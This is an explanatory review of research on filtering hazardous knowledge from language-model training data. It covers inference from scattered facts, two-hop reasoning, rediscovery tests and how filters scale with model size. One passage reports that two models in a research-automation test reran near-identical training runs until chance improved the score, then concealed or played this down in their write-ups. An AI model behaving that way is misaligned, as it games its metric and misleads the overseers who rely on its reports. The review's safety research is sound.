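They also trained models on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions. The models could then write a correct definition of most of the simple ones, such as $x + 14$, but struggled with more complicated ones. In another task, each document reported a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When asked to choose between the two figures, every model favored 80%, regardless of which coin it was trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin favored that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use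 this difference to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. A filter that judges documents one at a time would have no basis for removing any of these flips.

Treutlein and colleagues gave four tasks to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on all four, though the two models may differ in more than size. The researchers did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work.

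The experiment deliberately used famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 guessed Istanbul, even though its training data included distances from the hidden city to nearby Turkish towns. This bias towards familiar answers should make filtering more effective, because filtering makes the targeted facts rare.

### Following a description without examples

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can act on a description without having seen examples of the described behavior. They invented seven chatbots and trained GPT-3 on descriptions of them, including one of a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no replies from Pangolin. They then asked the model, in English, to answer a question as Pangolin would.

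After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it succeeded 17% of the time. When the training data also included examples from other chatbots, accuracy rose with model size in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1.

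Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions, so size mostly helped models act on them. Larger models also needed fewer examples to do either. A filter that relies on models failing to use what they can recite should therefore become less effective as models grow. But 300 paraphrases are far more than the four statements that remain in the beekeeping example.

The task became harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. The model then had to combine one document saying that the company made Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin answers in German. The best model succeeded 9% of the time.

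### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues also noticed that models learn many facts in one direction only, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model that reads "City 50337 is Paris" may learn to answer "What is City 50337?" but not "Which numbered city is Paris?" *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversal curse affects any relation with a valid inverse, not only statements with "is". Swapping the words in a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, the fact that every queen bee is a bee doesn't mean that every bee is a queen.

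Models seem to fail on reversed questions because of word order. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models had learned the concept of inverse relations but still failed on reversed questions. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

A single document that the filter misses often states a fact in only one order, so the reversal curse adds a little protection. But two authors may well put the same fact in different orders, a program that rewrites the training data may also reorder it, and a user can often turn a question around. The curse also applies less to facts that follow a rule. Treutlein and colleagues' models could work out a function's input from its output after seeing only the opposite order, perhaps because they could already invert arithmetic.

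### Joining facts from separate documents

Many inferences need two facts that never appear together. If one page says that City 50337 is Paris and another says that the Seine flows through Paris, a model could work out which river flows through City 50337. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Paris is the bridge, the thing that both facts mention.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, which requires combining both facts, and its answer, so that the models could learn how to handle such questions. On the remaining 243,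 the models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

Llama 3 8B combined some invented facts when both appeared in the same document. It also sometimes combined an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining. For example, the invented fact might be that a fictional person's favorite programming language was a particular real one, and the question would ask who created that person's favorite language.

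Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model stores a new fact in a form suited to naming the bridge entity but not to looking up other facts about it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found evidence for this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model trained on the statement that a person was now a citizen of Japan could repeat it, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often named the leader of the old one. Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the bridge entity with the state it normally has when it reads the new country's name. In one model, this raised accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. A training method that directly produces this state raised accuracy on the full set of questions to between 62% and 71%, depending on the model. The difficulty therefore comes from how ordinary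 further training stores facts, and better training can remove it.

Models join facts from pretraining more easily, and recent models are much better at it than older ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Memorization had inflated scores in earlier tests, but these questions were so odd that the models were unlikely to have memorized the combined answers. The table compares accuracy on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning. The three studies used different questions, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

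| Study | Model | Where the model learned the two facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Four models | Both in further training | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One in further training, one in pretraining | About 20% |
| Shi | Three models | One in further training, one in pretraining | 30% |
| Shi | Three models | Both in pretraining | 51–54% |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4 | Both in pretraining | 9.7% |
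| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4 | Both in pretraining | 31% |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Both in pretraining | 60% |

Progress has not been entirely steady, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

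Smaller models have difficulty combining facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, on what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question, about birth years given in the prompt. The models scored about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over other models when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

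In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial facts to find out why models that know two facts can fail to combine them. The models could use a fact as the second step of a two-step question only if it had been the second step of another question in training. Longer training didn't help if a model had seen the fact only as an isolated statement. This limit would help a filter, because a document that the filter missed may be the only place where its facts appear. But the limit disappeared when the researchers changed the design so that information passed through the same layers twice, so a change of architecture could remove this protection.

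### Does written reasoning close the gap?

Once a model has written "City 50337 is Paris", finding the river is an ordinary question about Paris. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine invented facts this way, but failed completely with the same facts when they didn't write out the intermediate step. In the test that mixed invented and real facts, Llama 3 8B answered 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out that step. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% if it had combined them perfectly. *Omanic* (2026) reports a similar loss on longer questions. When a model could answer each step correctly as a separate question, its direct answers to the whole question were right only about 60% of the time.

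Tests that forbid written reasoning are useful for studying what a model can do without it, but they underestimate what a filtered model could work out for a user who allows it. In that case, success depends on whether the model can recall each fact the inference requires.

### Reasoning also helps a model remember

Written reasoning also improves recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B on two sets of simple factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out. The study sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

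Part of the gain comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the share of questions it got right with a single answer rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Greenblatt saw a similar effect on two-hop questions, where adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60%.

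But meaningless filler never helped as much as real reasoning, because the content of the reasoning also matters. Models tend to recall facts related to the question as they reason, which makes the answer easier to find. The researchers extracted those facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

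Documents that the filter misses matter more than the exposure curves suggest, because researchers measured those curves without letting the models reason first. A model that sees a beekeeping fact four times may learn it too weakly to answer directly, but well enough to find the answer after recalling what it learned about smoke and insect scent from permitted text.

Repeated attempts help too. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is

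$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

The user still has to recognize the right one, which may be hard without the knowledge that the filter removed.

Reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored. A model that invents a related fact while reasoning is also more likely to give a wrong answer. A filtered model may invent such facts more often, since it knows less about the subject. The gains from reasoning were also smaller in more capable models, which recall more without it. The training data of these models are not public, so the experiments can't show how many exposures to a fact in training would help as much as reasoning does.

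### Removing the sentences that support a fact

The experiments on hidden cities and invented people added facts to models that had already been trained. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) came closer to filtering by training small models from scratch, with and without the sentences that support particular facts. One pair of models was trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

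The facts linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each fact, the researchers removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of them, unless that name was very common. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings.

| Training text | Facts tested | Learned from full text | Learned from filtered text | Facts that only the full model learned |
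|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

The full models had learned about 113 and 660 facts, and the filtered models missed roughly 46% and 40% of those because the supporting sentences had been removed. The overall scores fell by less because the filtered models also got some facts right that the full models had missed. For example, with most mentions of Warsaw removed, it was no longer a competing answer to Prague for the capital of the Czech Republic. This is a small instance of a problem Casper and colleagues raise, that filtering one subject may have unintended effects on another.

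More than half of the learned facts survived filtering, but this doesn't show that the models inferred them. The filter could miss names in unusual forms, and a model can guess a famous city without having learned the particular fact. Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which training sentences had most influenced the Wikipedia model's answers, and found that 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, while 19% mentioned both. Chance may explain some of the losses and gains, because they trained each model only once and gave the two models in a pair their text in different orders.

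Removing examples of a grammatical rule had a larger effect. Without negative statements containing words such as "any" and "ever" in the training data, accuracy on that rule fell from 86% to 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which models trained without phrases such as "a beautiful five days" still accepted them, apparently because related constructions remained in the data.

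### Inferences that would undo a filter

Two kinds of inference could defeat even a filter with perfect recall. A model could combine many weak observations into one conclusion, as with the distances to City 50337, or it could chain permitted facts to reach the forbidden one. Experiments show that models can do both, and that written reasoning makes chaining much easier. However, most of the experiments involve knowledge that no one had removed.

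Linking a new label to existing knowledge is much easier than rebuilding missing knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris before it was given the list of distances, and the experiment hid only which number stood for the city. A filter for Paris would also have removed the city's name, food and history, so the model could have used the distances to locate a point on the map but would have had little information about it. The arithmetic functions were similar, since the model could already do arithmetic and write programs.

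Two-hop questions also specify which facts to join. A question about the river in City 50337 names the starting point and both links. Someone with a practical problem may not know the links, so the model would have to find them among everything else it had learned. Long chains are also harder to complete. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never checks its work, it completes a ten-step chain about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, so modest gains in reliability could make long inferences practical.

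Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning than the tasks in their study. They were writing about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Greenblatt's results show that models have since become much better at combining facts, even without writing out their reasoning.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed the knowledge, but most of their facts, such as where someone was born, can't be inferred from anything else. A direct test would use facts that can be inferred from permitted text, such as why bees crowd together in winter. Researchers would remove every document that explains this behavior, leave insect physiology and physics in the corpus, and train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text. They would then question both models with written reasoning switched on.

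## Which hazardous knowledge can be reasoned out, and which must be learned?

A model might be able to reason out why bees crowd together in winter, but not when a county's beekeepers founded their association. As models get better at reasoning, how long a filter remains effective will therefore depend on the kind of knowledge it is meant to keep out.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Some knowledge follows from general principles and can be worked out without observing anything. One example is the proof that there is no largest prime number. Another is Thomas Hales's 1999 proof that hexagonal cells, like those in a honeycomb, divide a flat surface into equal areas with the shortest total length of wall.

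Other knowledge comes from searching through many candidates. Using only the rules of chess, which fit on a page, computers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and found seven-piece endgames in which a forced win takes more than 500 moves. No general advice about chess would lead a player to those moves. A beekeeper with 12 hives to visit can choose from about 20 million round trips, and a computer can find the shortest by measuring them all. These searches are practical because a computer can check each candidate by calculation alone.

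In practice, some facts have to be measured. Physics determines the boiling point of water, but calculating it accurately is very hard, and rough reasoning gives badly wrong answers. Extrapolating from water's closest chemical relatives, which all boil below 0 °C, puts its boiling point near −80 °C.

Practical skill comes from repetition. Someone who has memorized books on how to turn a glassblower's pipe as the glass softens will still ruin their first few vases.

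| Kind of knowledge | Example | Beekeeping example | What it takes to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of principles | There is no largest prime | Hexagonal cells need the least wall | Reasoning |
| Result of a checkable search | A 500-move chess endgame | The shortest route around 12 hives | Reasoning or computation, with a cheap test |
| Measured fact | The boiling point of water | A queen emerges 16 days after the egg is laid | An experiment, or a text that reports one |
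| Practical skill | Glassblowing | Lifting out a frame without crushing bees | Practice, with some help from text |

Most difficult projects, including dangerous ones, need several of these kinds of knowledge at once, which helps the filter. If a project depends on ten pieces of knowledge and a model can reconstruct only nine, the missing piece still stops the project, as long as nobody can guess it or look it up.

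### The rediscovery argument

A common argument against relying on filters is that a capable enough model could rediscover whatever they remove, so even a perfect filter would only delay it. People first discovered all of this knowledge without reading about it, and the model could do any reasoning that they did. It would also have a head start, because the filter leaves in most of the science done since.

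The argument's weak point is that the discoverers also ran experiments, often for decades, and many of those experiments failed. A model that can only read and write may have the texts they had, but it can't run experiments. The argument therefore works for theorems and for searches that a computer can check, but not for facts like the boiling point of water, unless the model can find a measurement or make one.

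But measured facts differ in how easily a model can infer them from the remaining text. Suppose a filter removes every mention of the boiling point of heptane, a simple hydrocarbon. The next smaller molecule in the series boils at 69 °C and the next larger at 126 °C. Without any experiment, a model could estimate heptane's boiling point as the midpoint, 97.5 °C, which is close to the actual 98 °C. The same method fails for water, and a model that had never seen the correct value couldn't easily tell whether its estimate was right.

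The head start is real, and its effect on a search can be enormous. Suppose a procedure involves $d$ choices with $b$ options each, so that there are $b^d$ combinations to try. With ten choices and eight options, that is

$$8^{10} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}.$$

A hint that settles five of the ten choices leaves $8^5 = 32{,}768$ combinations. A searcher whose background knowledge narrows every choice to two plausible options has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ left.

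Whether those numbers matter depends on how long each test takes. A computer that tests a thousand combinations per second would test all billion in about 12 days, so hints hardly matter. In a laboratory where each test takes a week, even 1,024 combinations would take nearly 20 years. Better reasoning reduces the number of combinations to test but doesn't shorten the chemical reaction in each test.

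Knowing that something is possible also helps, because it gives the searcher a reason to keep going. The original discoverers often lacked that knowledge. Filtering rarely removes it, because it appears in news stories and history books that don't explain how the thing works.

### Making models forget an algorithm

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed testing rediscovery by removing a result from a model, giving it only permitted axioms and tools, and checking whether it can derive the result again. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with 20 classic computer science algorithms. They trained three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to stop producing information about one algorithm at a time. They then gave the models programming problems with time limits based on the missing algorithm's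 speed. The models could run code, and after each failure a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong.

Without hints, the three models recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, even though each model had 128 attempts per algorithm. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rates as relatively easy, and none were among the six hardest.

Hints made a large difference. The table shows how often Gemma-4-12B, the most successful of the three models, solved the problem.

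| Missing algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest route through a network | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Moore's vote | Finds the majority item in a list in one pass | 0.0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Strassen | Multiplies large grids of numbers faster than the schoolbook method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| Hungarian | Assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
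| Average of all 20 | | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Moore's voting algorithm takes only a few lines of code. It cancels pairs of different items in the list, so that only the majority item can be left over. A model can test this method in seconds, but Gemma never produced it. Quick testing makes a search possible, but the search still has to generate the right candidate.

Even the prompts without hints asked for an algorithm that runs at a stated speed, which revealed that one existed. A user who half remembers a method could supply much more information. A step-by-step outline in ordinary language doubled Gemma's average, so a filter should remove outlines of a dangerous procedure as well as its details.

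A model trained to forget something probably retains traces of it, unlike a model that was never taught it, so Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit. That limit applies to models of this size, and the best current models are far more capable. Training the models to forget might also have damaged their ability to solve the problems, but their success with detailed hints suggests that they kept most of that ability.

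A second experiment suggests that models often rely on memory when they appear to reason. The researchers prevented four models that had not forgotten anything (two of them with 27 and 31 billion parameters) from writing the name of the relevant algorithm. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points, so ordinary benchmark scores probably overstate what a model could reconstruct after filtering. But given enough attempts, these models still solved an average of 92.5% of the problems at least once.

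### Where deduction is enough

Open mathematical problems provide a cleaner test. If nobody has found a proof, no training document contains it, just as if a perfect filter had removed it. Huang Xiaoyi (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Some came with proofs that a computer can check. According to Retraction Watch, the manuscripts solve or advance 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

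Filtering can't permanently keep a model from knowledge it can work out by reasoning. If a model can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, removing an old proof from its training data will at most delay it. The same probably applies to any result that follows from principles left in the data in a similar number of steps, if each step is as easy to check.

Models can also acquire such knowledge through later training. In reinforcement learning with verified rewards, a model tries many answers to a problem, and the training software reinforces those that an automatic checker accepts. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* compares this to natural selection and argues, contrary to other accounts, that it can produce new knowledge rather than only recombine the training data. Programs have learned to play chess well this way from the rules alone. A developer who filters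 the pretraining text but then trains the model on checkable problems in the same field may restore some of the knowledge the filter removed.

Software security is the hazardous field where the ability to reason out knowledge matters most, because a model can test a suspected flaw by running the program. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit abilities like offensive hacking, which are closely tied to defensive work.

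Some researchers think that models can't discover much by deduction alone. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, accepts that AI is rapidly mastering formal proof but argues that it has no way to invent new explanatory hypotheses. The paper's example is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little observational data. If Zahavy is right, models can't yet repeat the most original discoveries. That should reassure developers only a little, because a filter for a narrow subject leaves textbooks on the surrounding theories in the training data. A filtered model would usually have to apply an existing theory, which is much easier than inventing one.

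### When each check takes an experiment

Machine learning research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, but each may take hours and be expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a rediscovery test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. That technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes, but a different one would also count. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the original paper. Each got a starting method to improve on and 3,000 hours on AI training chips, but no internet access.

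On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training considerably, and when the researchers compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then concealed or played down this in their write-ups.

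Two newer models had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the original result, even when the researchers supplied the paper.

The test appears to support filtering, since the model that used what it remembered did best and the models without that knowledge achieved little. But the newer models may also have been better researchers in general. And if a model can't reproduce a method even with instructions, its failure to invent that method is weak evidence that it couldn't have had the idea. The test also covered only one technique.

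Models seem to do better when they don't have to carry out the experiments themselves. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 20 models designed experiments for eight research problems, while a separate program wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computation, though the margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores showed no such acceleration. A model that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, which matters most where experiments are slow.

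Being able to test ideas quickly also helps. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Fable contributed new ideas in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, while two earlier models mostly adjusted the length of training. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes an AI system that beat the best human code by more than 15% on one step of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Experts judged its strategy similar to the best human ones but better executed. But in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, people contributed some of the deeper ideas, including one that cut training time by 21%.

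### Models that stop at a year

Another way to test rediscovery is to train a model from scratch on only old text and ask it for something that people discovered later. This in effect filters out everything written after a certain date. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 isn't enough, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

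Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Turing described in 1936. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results on any of these.

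The researchers tested whether models trained only on text from before the digital computer could learn to program. They showed the models a few examples in Python, a modern programming language, and then set them new problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share, which grew slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the example was a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model had inferred that decoding reverses encoding, but this is far from inventing programming.

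Models trained on historical text are a poor guide to what a modern filtered model could do. Software had to transcribe their training text from paper, and Levine and colleagues found that training on uncorrected transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on text typed by people. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared historical and commercial models on questions about the years 1831 to 1930. The historical models were best at assigning high probability to the right answers, but couldn't match the commercial models when they had to write answers. If a historical model fails to invent the helicopter, the cause may be weak writing and reasoning.

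A success could also mislead, because date filters miss documents too. The 13-billion-parameter talkie model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter version learned about Roosevelt's presidency. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It notes that a model's failure to recall later events proves nothing unless the model can recall earlier ones. Likewise, before crediting a hazard filter for a model's failure to answer hazardous questions, a developer should check that the model can answer equally hard questions about permitted subjects.

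### Advice and practiced hands

A language model can't do physical work itself, so its effect on practical skill depends on how much its advice helps someone who has never done the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

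The result suggests that advice alone doesn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and models have improved a lot since then. We also can't tell from the overall result whether the novices lacked skill, asked the wrong questions or received poor answers.

A typical question in a written test of laboratory troubleshooting describes a failed experiment and asks an expert what went wrong. A comparable question in glassblowing would be why a vase cracked overnight. The usual cause is that it cooled too quickly, which a model could infer from how materials shrink as they cool. The right oven temperature for a particular type of glass is harder to infer, and most people would look it up in a table of measurements. A model that does well on such questions could be a useful adviser, but its score doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the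 advice.

A filter can remove written advice of this kind, but it can easily miss informal discussions like the beekeeping forum threads, where practitioners often share it. People still need hands-on practice, but the tips that shorten it may be in the documents the filter misses.

### What a filter can still protect

As models get better at reasoning, filtering should remain most effective for measured facts that nearby facts don't predict, and for practical advice that people learned by trial and error. It should be least effective for conclusions that follow from permitted science and for anything a computer can find and check. Measurements that fit a pattern, like heptane's boiling point, fall in between. To hide that number, a developer would also have to remove data on neighboring hydrocarbons.

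Casper and colleagues observe that, in published experiments, filters that remove an entire scientific or engineering domain seem to provide more durable protection than filters for niche scientific topics. This may be partly because a broad filter also removes related material from which a model could reconstruct the target knowledge. However, it also removes more of what legitimate users need. Developers of biological models face the same choice when they decide whether to exclude one family of viruses or its relatives as well.

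Tools change which facts filtering can keep from a model. A search engine makes any published measurement available, so filtering protects only what is hard to find online. An automated laboratory, in which robots carry out experiments that software designs, could supply measurements that nobody has published. A model could then find a measured fact by searching through experiments, though the search would still be slow and expensive. In the earlier example, 1,024 week-long tests would take nearly 20 years one after another, but about five months if a laboratory ran 50 at a time. If a model's choice of experiments reduced the number needed by a factor of 2.3, as in Sherburn's tests, the work would take about nine weeks. Nobody has shown that this advantage carries over from computer experiments to chemistry.

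Robots could also do some of the laboratory work that now requires practical skill. Physical experiments are still slow, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need for real-world data among the possible limits on AI progress. Where a filter's protection relies on experiments being slow, it depends on who can use an automated laboratory and whether its operators check what their customers are trying to make.

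## Does filtering a language model's data lose force as the model grows?

So far, filtering has worked better on larger language models than on smaller ones. Researchers have compared filtered and unfiltered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the filtered models fell further behind on the removed subject as size increased. If larger models could learn the subject from a few missed documents, the gap should have narrowed. But these models are small by current standards, and a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one while still getting better at the subject.

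### A test at one size

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest models in this research, with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. To train every model on the same number of tokens, they repeated a little of the remaining text.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so scores on the full set are weak evidence of knowledge.

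They therefore made two stricter versions. The first dropped every question that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The second hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, using 1,076 questions that still made sense in this form.

The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden. With the options shown, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered scores further. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

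These results show that a filter can work at 6.9 billion parameters. Every model was the same size, so the results can't show whether the filter would work better or worse on a larger one.

### Measuring the gap in compute

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Training was compute-optimal, so larger models were also trained on more text. They then measured each model's loss on medical articles, biology articles and papers about other subjects.

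A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into the compute slowdown $S$:

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{matched}}}$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{matched}}$ is the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on the target domain. Suppose a filtered model trained with 6,000 units of compute predicts beekeeping text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 200. Its compute slowdown is 30.

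For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold when the filter removed whole documents and over 7,000-fold when it replaced individual medical tokens with a blank. Both figures grew with model size.

A slowdown can also be expressed as a model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $N$ times the number of tokens. In compute-optimal training the number of tokens is itself proportional to $N$, so compute grows as $N^2$. An unfiltered model with the same medical loss would therefore have $N / \sqrt{S}$ parameters:

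$$\frac{1.8 \text{ billion}}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 330 \text{ million} \qquad \frac{1.8 \text{ billion}}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 22 \text{ million}$$

Document filtering thus set the largest model back to the level of an unfiltered model about 1/5 its size, and token filtering to that of one about 1/80 its size.

The two filters differ so much partly because medical words appear in all kinds of documents. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus as medical, but only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% of documents contained some medical text and stayed in. Models trained on the remaining documents still saw a lot of medical text, yet they fell further behind as they grew. The document filter's smaller slowdown is the better guide to current practice at developers who filter whole documents.

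### How far to trust the 7,000-fold figure

The 7,000-fold slowdown probably rests on an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford found $C_{\text{matched}}$ by drawing lines between the measured losses of their unfiltered models. The smallest of these had 61 million parameters and, by the $N^2$ rule, used about 890 times less compute than the largest, so the measurements can't directly support a slowdown above about 890-fold. The appendix also lists a 13-million-parameter model, which would be small enough to extend the measurements past 7,000-fold, but the paper describes using that size only to build a deliberately weak classifier.

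A slowdown above 890 means, without extrapolation, that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model did. The exact figure of 7,000 is much less certain.

Loss also overstates the effect of token filtering. These models were never trained to predict medical tokens, and the researchers had removed most other tokens from the medical test, so the test measured the very predictions that the filter had excluded from training. Rathi and Radford recognize this problem and also tested their largest models with questions.

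On two multiple-choice medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Their scores did not noticeably decline on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. The researchers also asked open questions of the kind people type into a search engine, and another AI model judged the replies. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, for example, the document-filtered model said that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect.

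These tests confirm that the filters removed real medical ability, but only at one model size. The evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow comes from measurements of loss.

### The same trend in rarer subjects

Roland and colleagues found a widening gap across a larger range of model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) were much rarer than medicine, each making up about 0.25% of the unfiltered training text. At each size, they trained one model on everything and another with the last three subjects removed. The filtered models did consistently well on general text and virology, but larger ones fell further behind the unfiltered models on the removed subjects.

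Roland and colleagues compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and measured how far through training the unfiltered model was when it reached the filtered model's loss. If it was halfway through, the slowdown was 2. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with smaller models that had finished training. The slowdown grew with model size in both studies, but the different methods mean the values can't be compared directly. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so their trend is less certain there.

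They suggest an explanation for the widening. A small model that reads about nuclear physics mostly learns grammar and common words, which it could also have learned from other text, so removing those pages has little effect on it. A larger model already predicts ordinary language well, so more of what it learns from the same pages is physics, which it can't learn elsewhere if those pages are filtered out.

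If this is right, the gap widens because the unfiltered model makes better use of the target documents. The filtered model doesn't have to get worse at the removed subject for this to happen, and it may even improve.

### A widening gap and a fixed threshold

For someone worried about misuse, what matters is whether a filtered model can do something dangerous. Its distance from an unfiltered model doesn't answer that. Two invented loss curves show the difference:

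$$L_{\text{unfiltered}} = 4\,C^{-0.10} \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = 4\,C^{-0.05}$$

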